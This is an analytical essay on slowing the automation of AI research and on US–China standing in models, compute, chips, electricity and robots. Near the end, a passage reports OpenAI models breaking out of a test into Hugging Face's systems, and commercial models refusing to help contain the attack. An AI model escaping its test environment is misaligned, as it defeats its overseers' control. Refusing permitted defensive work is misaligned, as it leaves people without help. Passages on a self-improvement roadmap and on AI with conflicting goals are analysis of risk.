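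The Institute for Progress (IFP) uses "pacing" in a narrow sense. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, building tools for particular fields, or making AI safer. This would slow the race to automate AI research and might speed up the races to automate research in other fields. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

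Most of IFP's 23 proposals are preparations. They include technology to verify what a data centre is doing, measures against distillation and the theft of models, and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. Some are meant to lengthen the American lead so that the country could slow down later without falling behind, though a rival might see the same measures as an attempt to win.

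*The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* gives a more general reason to treat the races differently. If automation makes almost everything easier to build, the order in which people build things matters more than whether they can build them. It would make sense to work on medicine and scientific tools first and leave technologies that weaken biological security until later.

Anthropic has begun to experiment with slowing down. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend). It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better AI, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very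 substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project disagrees, estimating that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the delayed training run can use what they discover. A new product will therefore arrive six weeks late, but the company's research will lose much less time.

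The shorter wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic repeated it with every new model. If each generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 16% longer, but if automation cuts the cycle to 30 days, the same wait makes it 47% longer. A wait of fixed length therefore slows research most when research is fastest, which is when caution seems most useful.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
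|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the AI Futures Project's median estimates and are very uncertain. Amodei has proposed requiring the longer wait by law. In principle, this separates the race to automate AI research from the race to automate other fields quite well, since a company could let chemists or mathematicians use a new model while its own AI researchers waited.

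The AI Futures Project wants to go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume development, but no faster than necessary to stay ahead.

### The case against slowing down

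Slowing AI research would delay the new medicines, scientific discoveries and faster economic growth that better models could bring. This is one reason Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The races to automate research in other fields would also slow, because many of them depend on general models. The effect would probably show quickly in mathematics. Drug development might be delayed less at first, because clinical trials already hold it up, but even a short delay matters to a patient waiting for treatment.

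A company or country that slows down alone may also give up its lead and gain little safety. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down, but not to that pace. The loss is greatest during an acceleration, when each month of lead is worth most. A company could pause earlier, when losing a month matters less, but its safety researchers would then study weaker models that may not have the problems they need to solve.

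Setting a good example might persuade rivals to follow. Amodei says other companies have often copied Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also has to race in order to lead by example, which encourages others to race faster. So far, rivals seem more likely to copy a practice that helps them recruit than one that delays them by months.

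Delay can itself be dangerous. Gan separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of having a powerful model in use. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs the period in which imperfectly safe models are in use. If all the danger came from use and was the same at every level of capability, slowing down would increase the total risk. This objection to slowing down depends on the danger ending when that period does, perhaps because the final AI helps to control its successors. If the danger doesn't end then, moving faster only brings people sooner to an AI they can't control.

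Chips would keep accumulating during a pause. With compute doubling every six months, a company that stopped its research for a year would resume with four times as much, and by Gan's square-root rule it could then work twice as fast. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chips as well, or by lifting the restrictions gradually, but limiting chips would also hurt customers and other fields of research.

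To enforce limits on AI research, officials would have to monitor data centres and decide which projects count, and they might misuse that power. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. This concern is serious for permanent limits on research compute, since a newcomer might never be allowed enough to catch up. Secret requests are worse in one respect, because outsiders can't judge whether they are justified.

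There may also be no explosion to slow down. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026, although METR has since found one at Anthropic. If returns to research are weak, a strict limit would sacrifice useful progress to prevent an explosion that wouldn't have happened anyway. This is a good argument against a long pause now, but a weaker one against thresholds that take effect only if progress accelerates, or against building the means to verify an agreement. Those means might take years to develop, and an acceleration might leave only months to do it.

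Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international agreements. If a few extra months are enough, the United States could use its lead to take that time. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. No company or country has a lead that long, so a slowdown of many years would probably depend on China's cooperation.

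## Where the United States and China stand in each race

Whether China would agree to slow down depends partly on which race it is trying to win and how far behind it is. The United States has the best models and the most compute. China leads in electricity, robots and most of the materials and parts used to make robots. In research outside AI, the leader varies by field.

### Frontier models and compute

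Since 2023, every model that set a new high on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin puts the current gap at only two or three months. He adds that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in April 2026. But Chinese models also cost about a tenth as much to use, he says, so their popularity is poor evidence that they are as good. Neither measure covers models that companies use only internally. American companies have far more compute for building such models, so the real gap may be larger.

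Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%. The gap has probably widened since then. Rhodium Group reports that American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

Chinese companies have kept up with American ones better than their small amount of compute would predict. By Gan's square-root rule, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute would progress a little less than half as fast and fall more than six months further behind every year. Chinese companies must therefore be getting much of their progress in other ways. They use published methods, train on the outputs of American models, rent servers abroad and sometimes buy smuggled chips. They have also found many efficiencies of their own. Rhodium Group thinks it will stay hard to tell how much of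 China's progress depends on American inputs until someone can track who rents the servers and who copies the models.

### What export controls have done

The United States and its allies have cut Chinese designers of AI chips off from the best foreign factories, chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that a lack of compute was the main reason China lagged. He said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses at each step), while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions. Rhodium Group explains that the shortage also affects talent, because a laboratory that runs fewer experiments trains fewer good researchers, and the best researchers prefer to work where there are more chips.

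Graylin objects that the gap narrowed as the controls got tighter, and that the controls have pushed China to build its own chips sooner. He and Liang could both be right, because ingenuity seems to make up for a shortage of chips much better when a company is catching up than when it is trying to get ahead. If so, the controls make it much harder for Chinese companies to take the lead but do little to stop them from following.

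Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's chip industry, according to Kyle Chan's article for Brookings. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

China's own production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 Chinese factories could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, depending on how many of the processors work and how much capacity goes to phones instead. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more advanced Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025. Memory may be the tighter limit. Every AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, South Korean and American companies control that market, and the Chinese firm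 CXMT has yet to show that it can make such memory in volume.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

Kyle Chan found that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones, though Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are among the exceptions. Most of his evidence is about what companies build. Moonshot trains a model to run on four-bit numbers so that it needs far less memory. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE sell a phone whose AI assistant operates other apps by itself, and several companies run driverless taxis.

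It is less clear that these companies chose a different goal. Chan attributes China's approach to both government policy and a shortage of chips and money. A company that is short of chips will work on efficiency whether it wants AGI or only a cheap chatbot, so efficient models aren't evidence of either goal. Adoption and physical products are better evidence of a different goal, since they take engineers and money away from frontier research. But they also bring in revenue that could pay for such research later.

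Since Chan wrote in March 2026, Chinese developers have become more open about their ambitions. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), considers self-improving AI a critical path to AGI, according to Li (2026), *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

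Researchers outside the companies are working on the same problem. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, creates variations of AI models, changes how they train and adjusts the data they learn from, in a continuous loop (New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes it). In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It divides self-improvement into five levels:

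| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement itself |

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels and put 75.4% in the first two and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, in the fifth. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) notes that these percentages describe research papers, and that nobody has shown gains that continue from one generation of models to the next. The levels measure how much control the AI has, not how fast it improves. Even at the fifth level, people could set the AI's goals and veto a release. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers hope self-improvement will help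 with the rising cost of developing AI. That is an obvious attraction in China, where chips are in short supply.

The roadmap shows that prominent Chinese researchers take self-improvement seriously, but it isn't government policy and doesn't indicate how much research Chinese companies have automated. No Chinese company appears to have published a figure to compare with the 26% of model research that Claude leads at Anthropic. The gap in the race to automate AI research is therefore largely unknown, although American companies' advantage in compute suggests that they are ahead.

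The Chinese government's clearest targets concern adoption. Its "AI Plus" programme aims for AI agents, applications and devices to exceed 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these figures vague and hard to measure. Yet in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

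The essay's warning is strong evidence that the Party has thought about the possibility of AGI, though not that it has a programme to build it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. Four days after the essay appeared, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

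Several Chinese companies appear to be racing for AGI with less compute, while their government appears mainly to want AI in factories, hospitals and offices. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they would see less reason to reach AGI first, because they would expect it to be a very useful tool rather than a permanent advantage. They might also see less reason to agree to a pause.

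### Research in other fields

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one AI platform. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, but it will be hard to tell whether it succeeds because nobody agrees on how to measure that productivity. American companies already spend far more on research than the government does, so the mission's main contribution is likely to be equipment and data that companies don't have. The White House has noted that drug approvals stayed flat despite much higher funding, which is a good reason not to judge either country by its budget.

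China's programmes lean more towards industry. AI Plus covers scientific research along with manufacturing, education and health care. A national fund announced in March 2025 is meant to direct $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026). That is about $7 billion a year, compared with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on AI in 2026. The two sums pay for different things, and Chinese cities and provinces add a lot of their own money. Beijing and Guangzhou, for example, each have a $1.4 billion robotics fund. The government also encourages robot makers to pool their data, which few private competitors would do on their own.

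Which country gets better results depends on the measure. Graylin notes that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies tracked by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. But the institute ranks countries by their highly cited research papers, and a country can publish the best papers on a technology without being the best at making it. The largest batch of AI results in mathematics so far came from OpenAI, an American company. China's most visible results are in production. At a Chang'an car factory in Chongqing, more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help assemble a car every minute, at 20% below the usual cost.

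A lead in general models can become a lead in a particular field, as it has in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, although the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity data. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called this "one-way transparency", because Americans could see China's weaknesses but China could not see theirs. Rhodium Group thinks the same could happen in biology, chemistry and materials science. Graylin replies that such advantages are brief, since OpenAI soon publicly released a model that performed about as well on cybersecurity tests. That model was also American, so his example shows that one company's lead was short, but not necessarily that the country's was.

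The United States looks stronger in fields where a general model can do most of the research, and China in fields where progress depends on factories. Developing drugs and new materials takes both general models and factories, and neither country has published enough results to show which is ahead.

### Electricity, chips and robots

Physical capacity becomes more valuable as cognitive work gets cheaper, and China's position is much stronger here. The table's robot figures come from Grant-Chapman and colleagues, and the rest come from Rhodium Group.

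| | China | United States and others | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for data centres in 2030 | Enough for 280 gigawatts | Less than half as much in the United States | China has too few good chips to use it |
| Most advanced processors | Limited capacity at 7 nanometres | Taiwan's TSMC alone has over 11 times as much capacity below 7 nanometres | Phones and other devices use much of TSMC's capacity |
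| Older types of chip | 40% of production in 2025, up from about 17% in 2015 | 60% | Western firms still lead in high-grade chips for cars and industry |
| New industrial robots in 2024 | 295,000 | Fewer in all other countries combined | Foreign companies made 43% of China's robots |
| Strategic minerals | Largest refiner of 19 out of 20 | Largest refiner of one at most | Other countries have ore they don't refine |

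China has recently added roughly 100 gigawatts of coal power a year, and most of those plants run less than half the time, so data centres could use the idle capacity. But Huawei's best server system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. If that ratio holds, China's 280 gigawatts would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia's system. Rhodium Group thinks this would still be enough to match total American compute in 2030. In the United States, the obstacles are grid connections, permits and a backlog of equipment orders.

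China installs the most robots, but it is much less clear that its average factory is unusually automated. Grant-Chapman and colleagues put China's robot density at 166 per 10,000 workers, far below South Korea's 1,220 and Singapore's 818, while Rhodium Group writes that China is about to overtake Singapore and lead the world in robots per person. Both statements can't be true of the same measure, and the sources probably differ in how many workers they count. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that Chinese firms have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies.

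Chinese companies also sold most of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots bought in 2025. In many demonstrations, a person still steers the robot remotely. But robots used in real workplaces produce data for training better ones, and there is no equivalent of the internet for learning physical skills. If Tom Reed is right that AI gets good only at what it can practise, this is one of China's most important advantages.

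American robot makers depend heavily on Chinese parts. Morgan Stanley estimated that Tesla's Optimus robot would cost $131,000 without them, instead of $46,000. If such a robot could replace a worker who earns $30 an hour, as in Binder's example, it would pay for itself in about nine weeks of continuous work at the lower price and about six months at the higher one. Firms would buy it at either price, so the extra cost alone would not keep the United States out of an industrial explosion.

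A shortage of parts could hold back American robot makers. Robot motors need strong magnets, most of which contain dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all the world's supply of both. In October 2025 China announced that companies anywhere would need a licence to trade magnets containing as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium, then delayed the rule for a year as part of a truce with the United States. Opening a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. If China cut off supply, American manufacturers would be unable to buy a full replacement at any price for much of that time.

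China is vulnerable in a similar way. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of its market for chipmaking equipment, and the machines need regular servicing and spare parts. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to withhold servicing and parts for restricted equipment. Chinese factories could then gradually lose existing production. China could respond by withholding magnets, tungsten and other materials that the makers of those machines need.

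### Which country each feedback loop favours

In Forethought's account, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the answer to depend on which loop drives the acceleration.

| What drives the acceleration | Countries most involved | How widely power is spread |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | The United States | Possibly one country, or even one company |
| Software and chip technology | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | More widely |
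| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and many others | Broadly |

The 2026 evidence supports the first row well, since American companies already have the most chips and the best models. China's skill at improving efficiency would help it less than one might expect. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a technique that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient, but a rival with five times as many chips would gain five times as much extra computing power from it. Chinese companies usually publish such methods, and Graylin points out that American companies can then adopt them.

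The main weakness in this forecast is the assumption that the leader can keep its best methods secret. But even if Chinese spies stole an American company's model, China's shortage of compute would soon put it behind again.

The second row is also mostly right, because American chip companies can't do without suppliers in allied countries. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, control about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the most advanced processors, and Dutch and Japanese companies make essential equipment. But the row leaves out China's power to interfere with this supply chain. Even if AI designed a better chipmaking machine in a week, the manufacturer might still wait months for Chinese materials. China is also building its own equipment industry. Its five largest equipment firms have recently grown by about 36% a year, while foreign firms' sales in China have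 shrunk. The Chinese firms do not yet make a substitute for the most advanced lithography machines.

For the third row, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point to China's industrial base and its willingness to build quickly. The figures for electricity, robots and materials support them. But this kind of explosion includes the other two loops, so it also requires good AI chips, and China would need to catch up in making them or buy them. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly everything itself, which makes catching up plausible, though not soon.

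There is much less evidence for the Gulf states. They have energy and money and can approve large projects quickly, and Saudi Arabia is planning large data centres. But they make few robots and no advanced chips. They seem more likely to host an industrial explosion that other countries supply than to lead one.

The best case for the United States is that the loop favouring it should start first, because software research is easier to automate than factory work. If that loop is strong, American companies could gain years of progress before robots matter much, and use the resulting AI to design motors without rare earths or to make factories much quicker to build. China's exporters also need foreign customers, because its own market can't absorb everything its factories make. The United States and its allies could close their markets to Chinese robots and give their own manufacturers enough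 sales to catch up.

The best case for China is that a lead in industry lasts longer than a lead in software. Chinese companies have usually released something similar within months of an American breakthrough, while power plants, mines and networks of parts suppliers take years to copy. If the software loop fades early, American companies would have somewhat better AI but too few machines for it to control, while China could put slightly worse AI into far more factories. The earlier example of a country with a two-year head start and a rival with a larger industrial base would then describe the two countries fairly well, and the United States might never catch up in production.

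Much therefore depends on how strong the software loop is, which economists have found harder to estimate than any other quantity. If the odds are about even, as Forethought thinks, neither government can safely assume its strengths will decide the outcome.

### What other countries hold

Lists of American advantages often include things that belong to other countries. The United States needs Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines to make its best chips. Japan and South Korea could expand production of the grid equipment that American data centres are waiting for. China controls about 79% of the production of germanium, an ingredient of the optical fibre that connects AI chips, but Canada, Belgium and the United States have a small supply chain of their own. None of these American partners could win the race to automate AI research alone, but several could slow it down for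 everyone else.

In 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from all users a few days after launch. Rhodium Group reports that this strengthened demand in other countries for models that nobody can switch off. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also found that it couldn't rely on commercial models when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into its systems. It first asked commercial models for help, but their safety rules made them refuse, so it ran an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu on its own computers to contain the attack.

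Such cases help explain why Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31% for American ones. But downloads bring in little money, and a customer who downloaded one free model can easily replace it with another. Chinese companies have less revenue to spend on compute, which matters in the race to automate AI research. American companies also have the most popular AI websites. Among the top 20, Western sites get more than 15 billion visits a month, while Chinese sites get about a billion.

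Countries that make neither chips nor robots can choose whose to buy. India alone has announced data centres that would need nearly 20 gigawatts, and for now only American companies could supply chips on that scale. For mobile networks, cheap robots and connected machines, China is often the easier choice. By 2030, countries outside China and the American-led group should have about 3.3 billion 5G subscriptions, more than China and that group combined.
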